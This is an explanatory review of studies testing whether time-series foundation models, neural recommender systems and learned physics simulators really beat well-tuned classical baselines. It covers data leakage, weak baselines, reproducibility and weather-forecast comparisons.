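Foundation models for forecasting are trained on huge collections of time series and then forecast new ones without further training, so it is hard to keep test data out of the training data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that Chronos and TimesFM were tested on. Such overlaps are hard to spot when the same dataset has different names. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

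A test series can be contaminated even if the model never trained on it. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has learned the shape of that crash. If it is then tested on American share prices over the same weeks, it can reproduce that shape without being able to foresee a crash. To prevent this, the test period has to come after the training data ends.

Both problems favour foundation models over classical methods, which learn only from the series they forecast. In documented cases, overlap between training and test data improved scores by more than 50%. Public rankings have begun to account for this. IBM Research, for instance, described one of its models as first on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard for point forecasts "among zero-shot, replicable, models without data leakage".

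The choice of test data can also determine which model looks best. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 46% of the models could each have looked best on four datasets chosen to favor it.

### TimesFM-3 against the classical methods

Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that the model ranks first among pre-trained models on three public collections of forecasting tasks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench include automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS and the seasonal naive forecast among their baselines, but the announcement compares TimesFM-3 only with other foundation models. It also reports average ranks, which would be the same whether a model always beat its rivals by 1% or by 50%.

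Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided contamination by generating their own data from nine mathematical processes. Some of these match the assumptions of ARIMA or ETS exactly, while others, such as growth that levels off, match neither. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, for a total of 7,200 series across 36 scenarios. TimesFM-3 and five classical methods then forecast the next 12 steps of each series.

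The table shows each method's average MASE divided by that of the best method in the same scenario, so the best method scores 1.00. Theta is a classical method that won an earlier forecasting competition, and the combination averages the forecasts of Theta, ETS and ARIMA.

| Method | Typical scenario (median) | Worst scenario | Worst scenario with more than two seasonal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
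| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

(The last column leaves out two scenarios with only two seasonal cycles. It keeps all the non-seasonal ones.)

Across the 36 scenarios, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the best method's, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one scenario. But automatic ARIMA was nearly as good as TimesFM-3 in a typical scenario. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9.

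ARIMA's worst result came from monthly data covering only two years. With so little history, the automatic programs fitted non-seasonal models. On one such set of series, ETS had a MASE of 3.03, even though an ETS process had generated the data, while the seasonal naive forecast scored 1.14 and TimesFM-3 scored 1.15. Most of the classical methods' poor showing in the table therefore depends on including the seasonal naive forecast in the comparison. A later version of the experiment withheld the length of the cycle, so the methods had to test for it. The worst ratios were then almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA hadn't improved, but the seasonal naive forecast had become much worse.

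With at least four cycles of history, the order reversed, and automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. The seasonal naive forecast also beat TimesFM-3 on these data at every length, so a leading model of 2026 can still lose to a trivial baseline. The classical methods had one advantage, because the researchers gave them the cycle length of 12 steps. Also giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year made it less accurate in seven of eight scenarios.

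TimesFM-3 was less consistent at long horizons. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory had the models forecast 48 steps, ARIMA's worst case over the last 24 was better than TimesFM-3's. On series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the end, and two other foundation models also forecast a decline. The seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.11 on these series, compared with 8.37 for TimesFM-3. At 12 steps, four other foundation models were less consistent than TimesFM-3, with worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, which were no better than ARIMA's on the whole.

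The results were closer on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, TimesFM-3 had an error (MASE) of 0.929, compared with 0.939 for automatic ARIMA and 1.306 for the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 was level with the competition's fifth- to seventh-placed entries and behind the top four. When the input was only the last 24 months of each series, TimesFM-3 had a larger lead, with an error of 1.046 compared with 1.175 for ARIMA.

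The M4 series may have been in some models' training data, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested the models on 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average error (MASE), at 0.540, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference could be due to chance.

The foundation model can still be the better choice when the two methods are equally accurate. Automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core because it tries many formulas, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on a 12-thread processor. For a retailer with a hundred thousand products and nobody to check each forecast, TimesFM-3's speed and good worst-case accuracy may matter more than a small loss of accuracy on seasonal items, but its licence forbids commercial use. The nine processes are only a partial guide to real series, since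 they resembled just under half of the M4 series.

### How much history the classical methods need

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) also found that foundation models have an advantage on short histories. It compared them with the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees on 30 datasets, fitting the classical methods on between 2% and 100% of the training data. The best foundation model stayed ahead at every training size on 16 datasets. On six others, a classical method caught up using 5% of the data or less, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. With all the data, the best classical method was ahead on 12 datasets.

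These results come from older foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama), so newer ones might do better. But several features of the study favour the foundation models. Most of the datasets are public and well known, so they may have been in the models' training data. ETS and ARIMA could learn from at most 200 recent observations and couldn't represent cycles longer than 24 steps, such as the daily cycle in 15-minute data, which has 96. The researchers also averaged some large collections into a single series, which removes much of the variety that forecasters face in practice.

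Jerome and Simon suggest starting with a foundation model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training observations. Hoping to find a more general rule, they trained a program to predict from a dataset's features whether and when a classical method would catch up. It was right 40% of the time, less than the 53% they would have gotten by always guessing that the foundation model would stay ahead.

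### Series that are mostly zeros

When most values in a series are zero, as with spare parts, rare illnesses and slow-selling goods, a trivial baseline can win because of how the test measures error. In one part of their simulation, Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated demand that was zero about 70% of the time. A forecast of zero for every period had a MASE between 0.67 and 0.72, lower than TimesFM-3's at every length. MASE favors forecasts near the median, which for these series is zero or close to it, even though a shop that followed the zero forecast would have nothing to sell. When the researchers used the average of TimesFM-3's predicted range instead of its median, its squared error improved to about that of a simple average of past demand.

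For many decisions, the timing of the next event matters more than its size. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well 12 foundation models, including TimesFM-3, could rank the next 64 hours or days by how likely each was to contain an event such as a purchase or taxi pickup. The baseline was a simple summary, such as how often events had occurred at the same point in past cycles. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one, the largest gain by any foundation model over the baseline on any of five datasets was 0.031, on New York taxi pickups, where the baseline scored 0.185. On a second measure, which gives less weight to the top of the ranking, the typical foundation model did worse than the baseline on all five datasets.

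Part of the problem is again that seven of the 12 models forecast the median, which is zero whenever an event is less than 50% likely. A day with a 1% chance of a sale then gets the same forecast as a day with a 49% chance. Averaging each model's predicted range instead improved most of these models' rankings.

Schoess and von Wangenheim trained small linear models to predict events from the internal activity of six of the foundation models. The linear models beat the original forecasts in 29 of 30 cases. As a control, they compared the foundation models' learned weights with random ones, and the learned weights gave better rankings for five of the six models. Most of the models had therefore learned something useful about when events happen, though their original forecasts reflected little of it.

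## Did neural recommender systems improve on nearest neighbours?

Neural recommender systems usually did not improve on nearest neighbours on public datasets. Researchers who properly tuned nearest neighbours and other older methods found that these matched or beat most of the neural recommenders they could rerun. Neural methods do better on some datasets, especially those where long histories matter, and large companies have reported gains from them in live tests on users.

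A recommender system ranks items, such as films or products, by how likely a particular person is to choose them. In the standard research version, the system learns only from records of who chose what. Researchers hide some of each person's choices, have the system rank the items that person might choose next, and check how high the hidden items rank. A common measure, NDCG@10, counts the hidden items in the top ten, gives more weight to higher positions, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The usual trivial baseline recommends the most popular items to everybody.

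### How the older methods work

Item-based nearest neighbours recommends items that attracted the same people as the ones a user has already chosen. It scores the similarity of two items like this:

similarity = (people who chose both) / (√(people who chose the first × people who chose the second) + h)

Suppose h is 0, and four people have watched *Alien*, four *Dune* and nine *Casablanca*. Three of the *Alien* viewers have also watched the other two films, but the fourth, Maria, has watched only *Alien*. The similarity of *Alien* to *Dune* is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75, and its similarity to *Casablanca* is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. The method therefore recommends *Dune* to Maria, while the popularity rule would recommend *Casablanca*. If she had watched several films, the method would add up each candidate's similarities to all of them.

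The setting h reduces the effect of coincidences. If one *Alien* viewer has also watched an obscure film that nobody else has seen, its similarity to *Alien* is 1/√(4 × 1), or 0.5. *Casablanca* has the same similarity, but the obscure film's score is based on only one person. Raising h to 2 lowers the obscure film to 0.25 and *Casablanca* only to 0.375. The user must also choose how many neighbours to count, and poor choices can make the method a weak baseline.

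Matrix factorisation gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, and adjusts them until multiplying the lists together reproduces the known choices. If Maria's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, and those for *Dune* are 0.8 and 0.2, her score for *Dune* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If *Casablanca* has 0.1 and 0.9, her score for it is only 0.18. The first number might turn out to track a taste for science fiction, although nobody specifies this in advance. The length of the lists is an important setting, and good values range from dozens to thousands.

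Linear models and random-walk methods are two other kinds of simple baseline. A linear model scores an item for a person based on their other choices. A random-walk method steps from a person to an item they chose, then to someone else who chose it, and then to the second person's other items.

### Twelve neural recommenders rerun

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers on neural recommenders at four leading conferences. They could rerun only seven of the methods, and nearest neighbours or random walks often beat six of those.

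Two years later, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) published the main study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They searched six conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed a neural method for the standard task. They found 26, and could obtain working code and at least one of the original datasets for 12. They reran each of these 12 methods with its original data and measures, and tried 50 settings for each baseline.

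Nearest neighbours and similarly simple methods beat eight of the 12 neural methods. When the researchers added linear models and matrix factorisation to the baselines, only one neural method was still clearly better, and only on one dataset.

Not all of the other 11 lost on every dataset. Two of them, which also used descriptions of the items, lost on three datasets out of four but won on a very sparse one, where the training data held a single choice per person. Neural Collaborative Filtering, which many later papers used as a baseline, lost to nearest neighbours on one dataset; on the other, it beat nearest neighbours but not the linear models and matrix factorisation.

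The exception was Mult-VAE, a network that compresses a person's choices and then reconstructs them. It beat every nearest-neighbours method by a large margin on both of the datasets where the researchers could reproduce its results. It also beat the linear models and matrix factorisation on one of those datasets, but SLIM, a linear model, did better on the other when tuned for the measure being compared. Mult-VAE took 21 minutes to train on a large set of film ratings, compared with almost two hours for SLIM and about three minutes for EASE, a newer linear model.

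CMN, a network with an added memory component, shows how much tuning can matter. Its inventors compared it with item-based nearest neighbours, but with h fixed at 0. The 2019 study tried values of h up to 1,000 and between 5 and 800 neighbours. Nearest neighbours then beat CMN on all four measures on Pinterest data, and on three of the four on a collection of scientific articles.

On a third dataset, Epinions, CMN beat nearest neighbours, but both did worse than the trivial baseline of recommending the most popular items. That baseline put the hidden item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN and 38% for the best nearest-neighbours method. Epinions is a poor test of personal recommendations because its users' choices are so concentrated on a few items.

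Some of the published leads came from faulty tests. In at least seven of the 12 cases, the original code used the test data to decide when to stop training or which score to report. The test set shared with SpectralCF looked nothing like a random sample of the data, and on new random samples the method lost even to the popularity rule. DELF did very well on a music dataset in which more than half of the test items never appeared in training. It tended to rank such items near the top, although it could have learned nothing about them. Its lead disappeared when the researchers left those items out.

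The study gave the baselines some advantages too. It tuned them anew but kept the published settings for all but one of the neural methods. That is reasonable when the data are the same, but more tuning might have helped the neural methods. EASE came out in 2019, so none of the original papers could have included it. Each neural method was also compared with several baselines, and the best baseline varied by dataset, whereas a developer has to choose one method before seeing the test results.

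### The 14 papers that nobody reran

In the 2021 study, simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural methods (92%) whose papers had usable code and data. The rate across all 26 papers could be anywhere from 42% (11/26), if simple methods would have beaten none of the other 14, to 96% (25/26), if they would have beaten all of them.

| Baselines | Beaten, of the 12 rerun | Lowest possible rate for all 26 | Highest possible rate for all 26 |
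|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours and similar methods | 8 | 31% | 85% |
| The same, plus linear models and matrix factorisation | 11 | 42% | 96% |

These bounds are so wide because they assume nothing about the missing papers. Three failures among the 14 would be enough to bring the total to more than half of the 26. That seems likely, given how the other 12 fared, unless researchers with strong results were much less willing to share their code. The team wrote to the authors whose code was missing or didn't run, and got no reply for 10 of the 14 papers.

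### Matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M

Older research often had a different task, predicting how many stars a person would give a film. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) revisited MovieLens 10M, a set of film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, roughly the typical error in stars.

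Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, among the worst on the benchmark. When Rendle and his co-authors, all at Google, set it up carefully, its error fell to 0.7633, slightly below the best reported result for a newer method, 0.7634.

A lead of 0.0001 is effectively a tie, since the spread between runs of a method on this benchmark can be several times larger. But even a tie means that five years of new methods had not beaten matrix factorisation on this benchmark, despite apparent progress. The researchers then lowered the error to 0.7485 by adding two extensions, both about ten years old, that take account of when people rated films and which films they rated. That gain of about 0.015 is nearly as large as the 0.018 reported for new methods between 2013 and 2017.

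The earlier papers followed good practice in many ways. They used public data and a simple test, and several reported statistically significant gains. But a significance test measures how much a result varies within one set-up, so it can't detect a baseline that was badly set up. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning.

They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, which ran until 2009 and offered a prize for cutting the error of the company's own recommender by 10%. During the contest, teams lowered the error of basic matrix factorisation on one set of ratings from about 0.94 to 0.9156, just by learning to run it better. Later, the leading teams needed a year to lower the error by 0.01. Netflix rewarded a low error however old the method was, while a researcher who improves an old baseline may struggle to publish the result.

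### Diffusion recommenders

The pattern has continued in newer research, including work on diffusion models. These models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise that was added to data in steps. Diffusion recommenders add noise to the record of a person's choices, or to numbers derived from it, and then try to recover the person's real preferences.

In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) tested nine diffusion methods from the 2023 and 2024 editions of SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation research. They could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results, and well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat the published scores.

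An earlier version of the study gives details for four of the nine. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) compared them with 18 baselines, again trying up to 50 settings for each. On book purchases from Amazon, item-based nearest neighbours scored an NDCG@10 of 0.0743. The basic version of DiffRec, the earliest of the four, had a published score of 0.0451, and its best variant had 0.0565. Matrix factorisation scored at most 0.0387, so a paper that used it as the only older baseline would have shown a real lead for diffusion.

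On film ratings, another model, GiffCF, had a published score of 0.0962, higher than the best main baseline's 0.0922. But it averaged 0.0842 over ten new runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0121, so the published score looks like a lucky run. Its inventors had also tuned it on the test data. When Benigni and colleagues tuned it without that data, its average fell to 0.0712.

The winning baseline is sometimes an older neural network. On one version of a dataset of Yelp reviews, Mult-VAE was among the two best methods and beat the newer diffusion model CF-Diff. That result isn't evidence against neural networks in general. The researchers also used the published settings for the diffusion models, and they accept that more tuning might have improved DiffRec.

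They also doubt that diffusion suits the task. An image generator starts from pure noise and can produce countless acceptable pictures. A recommender that started from noise would have no information about the user, so these models add only a little noise to the user's data, often in ten steps or fewer. The test then scores them on recovering one particular list of choices, which older noise-removing networks already did.

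Other kinds of neural recommender have had similar problems. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined models designed to infer what a user is looking for and found that at least one traditional model consistently beat each of them. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found faulty data splits and leaks of test data among ten papers on graph-based methods. However, Benigni and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which some graph neural networks beat the traditional methods on some datasets.

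The 2019, 2021, diffusion and intent-aware studies aren't independent of one another, because Ferrari Dacrema worked on all of them. But the Google team reached a similar conclusion about a different task, and a group at Michigan State University and Airbnb partly did too.

### Predicting the next purchase

That group studied sequential recommendation, which predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of their earlier ones. Many recent systems for this are generative, meaning they produce a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence.

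Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, built a rule that needs no training on the recommendation data. It records which items people chose immediately after which others. To make a recommendation, it takes a person's last one or two items, finds the items within three steps of them in these records, and ranks those mainly by how similar their descriptions are to those of the recent items. The rule still relies on a large language model, which converts the descriptions into numbers for comparison.

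On four Amazon datasets, the rule beat all seven learned models in the comparison, including four recent ones. Its NDCG@10 was 2.90% on sports goods, compared with 2.10% for the best learned model, and 4.34% on CDs, compared with 3.01%. It still led on sports goods when the researchers changed the language model. These datasets matter because 86.6% of the 94 papers on generative recommenders that the researchers surveyed used Amazon reviews.

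The rule came first on five of the 14 datasets and second on another five. A learned model, though not always the same one, won on the nine datasets where the rule did not come first. The rule lost badly on film ratings, scoring 9.39 against 14.21, and on news articles, scoring 5.51 against 13.87.

To test whether the length of people's histories explained this, Han and colleagues restricted two of the neural models to each person's most recent item. This made almost no difference on the Amazon beauty data, where one model scored 3.33 instead of 3.31, but it made the models much worse on films and news. The neural models can therefore learn from long histories, but several of the most popular benchmarks barely test this. The neural models also did better than the rule when the next item was more than three steps away. Han and colleagues say their results don't show that modern recommenders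 are ineffective.

Such flaws in the data can survive repeated checking. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveyed 50 papers from the reproducibility track of the main recommender-systems conference. Seventeen each re-examined a single earlier paper. Of these, 13 added algorithms to the comparison, but only 8 added a dataset, and MovieLens and Amazon data were among the most common choices throughout. Adding algorithms can expose a weak baseline, but it can't show whether a result holds on other data. The survey didn't count how many of the re-examined results held up, so it gives no newer failure rate to compare with the 2021 figure.

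Researchers are also trying to make the tests more uniform. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a common testing program for 14 diffusion recommenders. It standardizes details such as how to split the data and how many noise steps to use. They designed it without assuming that diffusion beats other methods.

### Live tests on users

The strongest evidence for neural recommenders comes from live tests, in which companies show a new system to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Meta's HSTU was one of the models that lost to the simple rule on all four Amazon datasets, but *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024) reported that a version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved a measure of engagement by 12.4% in a live test. In 2025, the Chinese video company Kuaishou reported that its generative recommender, OneRec, had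 increased watch time by 1.6%.

These results are consistent with the losses on public data. The Amazon sports dataset has about 36,000 people with an average of eight choices each, which is little data for a model built for long histories. Meta can train on the histories of billions of users. A live test also measures how people respond to the recommendations, whereas a test on old records gives no credit for suggesting something a person would have liked but never came across.

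But the live tests compared the new systems with the companies' existing recommenders, and Meta's was already a neural network. The tests are good evidence that one neural system improved on another at very large scale, but they don't show how well a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour method would have done with the same users. Outsiders also can't rerun the tests, and people may watch more videos without being happier with what they see.

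## Do learned simulators beat ordinary numerical solvers?

Learned simulators now beat the leading physics-based model on most measures of weather forecasting, but most published claims that they speed up other fluid simulations rest on unfair comparisons. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat an ordinary solver and found that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

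### How an ordinary solver trades accuracy for time

Partial differential equations describe how quantities change across space and time. They govern the flow of air and water, the spread of heat and the behaviour of plasma in a fusion reactor. Mathematicians can solve few of them exactly, so a numerical solver divides space into cells and time into steps, then computes each cell's next value from the current values in and around it. Smaller cells usually give a more accurate answer but require more computation.

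A learned simulator is usually a neural network trained on solutions from an ordinary solver. Once trained, it may produce new solutions much faster, which would help an engineer who has to simulate thousands of slightly different wings. Many papers report how many times faster the network is than the solver that produced its training data.

That figure can be very misleading. Suppose the ordinary solver uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the network is only as accurate as the same solver on a grid of 8 by 8. The coarse grid has 64 cells instead of 4,096, so each time step takes 1/64 of the work. It also needs fewer steps if the solver is explicit, meaning that it calculates new values directly from the current ones. In such a solver, errors grow out of control if a step is much longer than the time a signal takes to cross one cell. Cells eight times as wide allow steps eight times as long,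 so the total work falls by a factor of 64 × 8, or 512.

The ordinary solver runs about 500 times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one. A network that ran 300 times faster than the fine-grid solver would look like a great advance, even though the coarse-grid solver would be faster still and just as accurate. Readers may not notice the problem from pictures of the results, because coarse and fine solutions often look alike.

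### Weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers

McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. The learned and ordinary solvers must be either equally accurate or equally fast. The ordinary solver must be efficient for the equation being solved, since a good choice can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

A review of papers up to April 2023 found 82 that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid mechanics and compared its speed with an ordinary solver's. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four reported that it did worse, and two had similar or mixed results. At least 41 of the 76 did not compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and 25 did not use an efficient ordinary solver, including some papers with both flaws. Another two comparisons were doubtful, and 14 were fair.

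The papers with fair comparisons claimed smaller gains. Their largest headline speed-up was four- to fivefold, while one paper with a weak baseline claimed a millionfold speed-up.

The 79% measures how often the comparison was weak, not how often the learned simulator lost. It depends on expert judgement, because even specialists can struggle to predict which ordinary solver will be fastest on a given equation. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. They also wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. In seven replies the authors agreed with them, in two they added information, and in six they disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries as a result.

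### Ten comparisons repeated

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, which beat the learned solver in seven. One of those seven solvers was for the Poisson equation, which many flow simulations use to find the pressure. Its inventors had reported a two- to threefold speed-up, but it was about 1,000 times slower than a standard direct method. A much-cited method for two-dimensional flow by Kochkov and colleagues was as much as 80 times faster than its original baseline, but slightly slower than the stronger one.

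The learned solver kept an advantage in the other three:

- **The Fourier neural operator (FNO), by Li and colleagues.** This network, which represents a flow partly as a sum of waves, had a published speed-up of up to 1,000-fold. Against the stronger baseline it was seven times faster, with the network on a graphics processor and the baseline on a laptop's ordinary processor.
- **A second method for fluid flow, from another paper by Li and colleagues.** Its speed-up also fell from about 1,000-fold to sevenfold.
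- **A learned approximation for coarse grids, by Bar-Sinai and colleagues.** It had needed four to eight times fewer grid values than the original baseline, and needed two to four times fewer than the stronger one.

Learned solvers' losses in seven of ten cases don't give a failure rate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very efficient ordinary solvers exist. Learned solvers might do better on problems where ordinary methods are slower.

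### The cost of training

Even a fair speed-up leaves out the cost of producing the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many simulations a learned solver must run before it saves any time overall:

runs to break even = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (cost of one ordinary run − cost of one learned run)

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, included data generation and training time when they assessed a demonstration from the original Fourier neural operator (FNO) paper. The demonstration needed 30,000 simulations. Each took the network 0.005 seconds and the ordinary solver 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speed-up. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours, and the ordinary solver could have run all the simulations in just over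 18. Overall, the network was therefore about 1.5 times as fast, and it broke even after about 20,000 simulations.

Those figures don't correct for the difference in accuracy. If an equally accurate ordinary solver took only seven times as long as the network, as in the replication, the network would need roughly 1.4 million runs to make up for the same 12 hours.

Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point for slow flow through a porous material such as rock. They compared FNO with an efficient ordinary solver run on the coarsest grid that matched FNO's accuracy. On a 64 by 64 grid, with 1,000 training solutions, FNO was 13 times faster per run and broke even after about 31,000 runs. At 512 by 512, it needed about 920,000 runs.

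FNO's error depended mainly on how much training data it had, and running it on a finer grid hardly made it more accurate. The ordinary solver could therefore still match it on a coarse grid, avoiding the slow fine-grid runs where a learned solver might be expected to gain most. With 500 training solutions or fewer, FNO at the finest resolution took longer per run than an equally accurate ordinary solver, so it could never make up for its upfront computing time.

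Most of the set-up favoured FNO, which ran on a graphics processor while the ordinary solver ran on a single processor core. However, the researchers didn't tune FNO. Tuning would have lowered its error but increased the computation needed for training.

FNO was more accurate than an older shortcut, the reduced-basis method, which builds each new solution from a small set of standard patterns. The best possible combination of 30 patterns had an error of 2.1%, compared with less than 0.8% for FNO with at least 1,000 training solutions. Learned solvers can therefore be worthwhile when a project needs tens of thousands of similar simulations or already has the training data.

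### Missing failures and later work

McGreivy and Hakim found signs that researchers in this field leave out their failures. Of 232 abstracts that described experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds and none mentioned only negative ones.

They also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which usually have to learn to satisfy the equation again for each new problem. The main review had left these out because they are generally much slower than ordinary solvers. Only seven of the 60 papers reported how their speed or computing needs compared with an ordinary solver's, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers in the main review that claimed to beat an ordinary solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. Part of this difference arises because a paper could enter the main review only if it compared speeds. But all 60 papers used an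 ordinary solver to check their accuracy, so the people who wrote them very probably knew how fast it was.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes trying physics-informed networks on fairly simple plasma equations as a doctoral student. The networks failed, and McGreivy presented the results only as a poster at an obscure conference.

Johannes Brandstetter, whose own solver was among the seven that lost, replied to the review in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He accepted that fair comparisons had been a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems. Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that provides AI-driven simulations, has also argued that learned solvers might do better on complex industrial problems, a claim the ten replications don't test.

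No comparable count seems to exist for papers from 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether weak baselines have become less common. Some researchers are more open about them. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which uses language models to write ordinary solvers, warns that its comparison with neural solvers is unequal because their scores came from earlier papers, while its own method had extra rounds of debugging and refinement. But *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still treats weak baselines as a cause of inflated claims.

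Huang and colleagues found that none of the main benchmark collections combines strong ordinary solvers, reduced-basis methods and tests under unfamiliar conditions. Which network looks better can also depend on the collection. FNO beat U-Net, a convolutional network, on all 11 tasks in one collection, but on only 43% of the tasks in another and 20% in a third.

Stephan Hoyer, who led a Google Research team that had independently reached similar conclusions, called the review "a nice summary" of why Hoyer had moved on to weather and climate.

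### Weather forecasting

Physics-based weather models also solve fluid equations on a grid, but developers of learned weather models can't easily weaken the baseline, because the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has spent decades improving its physics-based model and publishes the model's scores.

Forecasters also use two trivial baselines. Persistence predicts that the weather will stay as it is now, and it works well for the next hour or so. Climatology predicts the average for that place and time of year, which is hard to improve on several weeks ahead. For the period in between, the strong baseline is ECMWF's operational ensemble. ECMWF runs its physics-based model about 50 times with slight variations, because small errors in the starting conditions grow. If 15 of 50 runs predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

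Since 2025, ECMWF has also run a learned model, the AIFS, both as a single forecast and as an ensemble. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its medium-range errors were typically 5–15% lower than the physics-based model's. For rain and snow, the improvement amounted to between half a day and a day of extra warning. The AIFS was ahead even though a recent upgrade had given the physics-based ensemble its largest single improvement in upper-air scores since 2011.

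The AIFS does worse than the physics-based model on the strength of tropical cyclones, which it tends to underestimate, but predicts their position better. Results for wind near the ground are mixed. In ECMWF's *Newsletter #185*, the physics-based ensemble was more accurate at weather stations, but the centre's advisory committee later judged the AIFS better, especially over Europe. The AIFS also uses a coarser grid, of about 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the physics-based model remains "indispensable" for fine detail and for simulating how the atmosphere interacts with the rest of the Earth system.

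The learned model also depends on the physics-based one for its starting conditions. When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system in May 2026, it had to upgrade the AIFS on the same day, because the old AIFS did worse with the new starting conditions. The published scores for 2025 predate both upgrades.

### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested three learned models on temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. The baseline was HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The more an event exceeded the previous record, the more the learned models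 underestimated it.

However, a test that includes only the days when a record fell favours models that predict too many records, because it ignores false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed records and false alarms on data from 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while a learned model called Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES predicted didn't happen, compared with 29% of Aurora's.

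HRES generally ranked first when only records that actually occurred were counted, but it ranked last at longer lead times on a measure that included false alarms. That measure can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a similar miss, whereas a city preparing for heatwaves might want misses penalised more. After the researchers corrected for each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, the forecasts were about equally informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a similar correction and found that the learned models did better on records.

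False alarms may not fully explain the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by whether the model predicted a record, rather than whether one occurred, and HRES still performed better.

Single forecasts are also hard to compare because a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. It tests two learned models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. It also includes a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, because most forecasting centres correct a model's raw output before using it.

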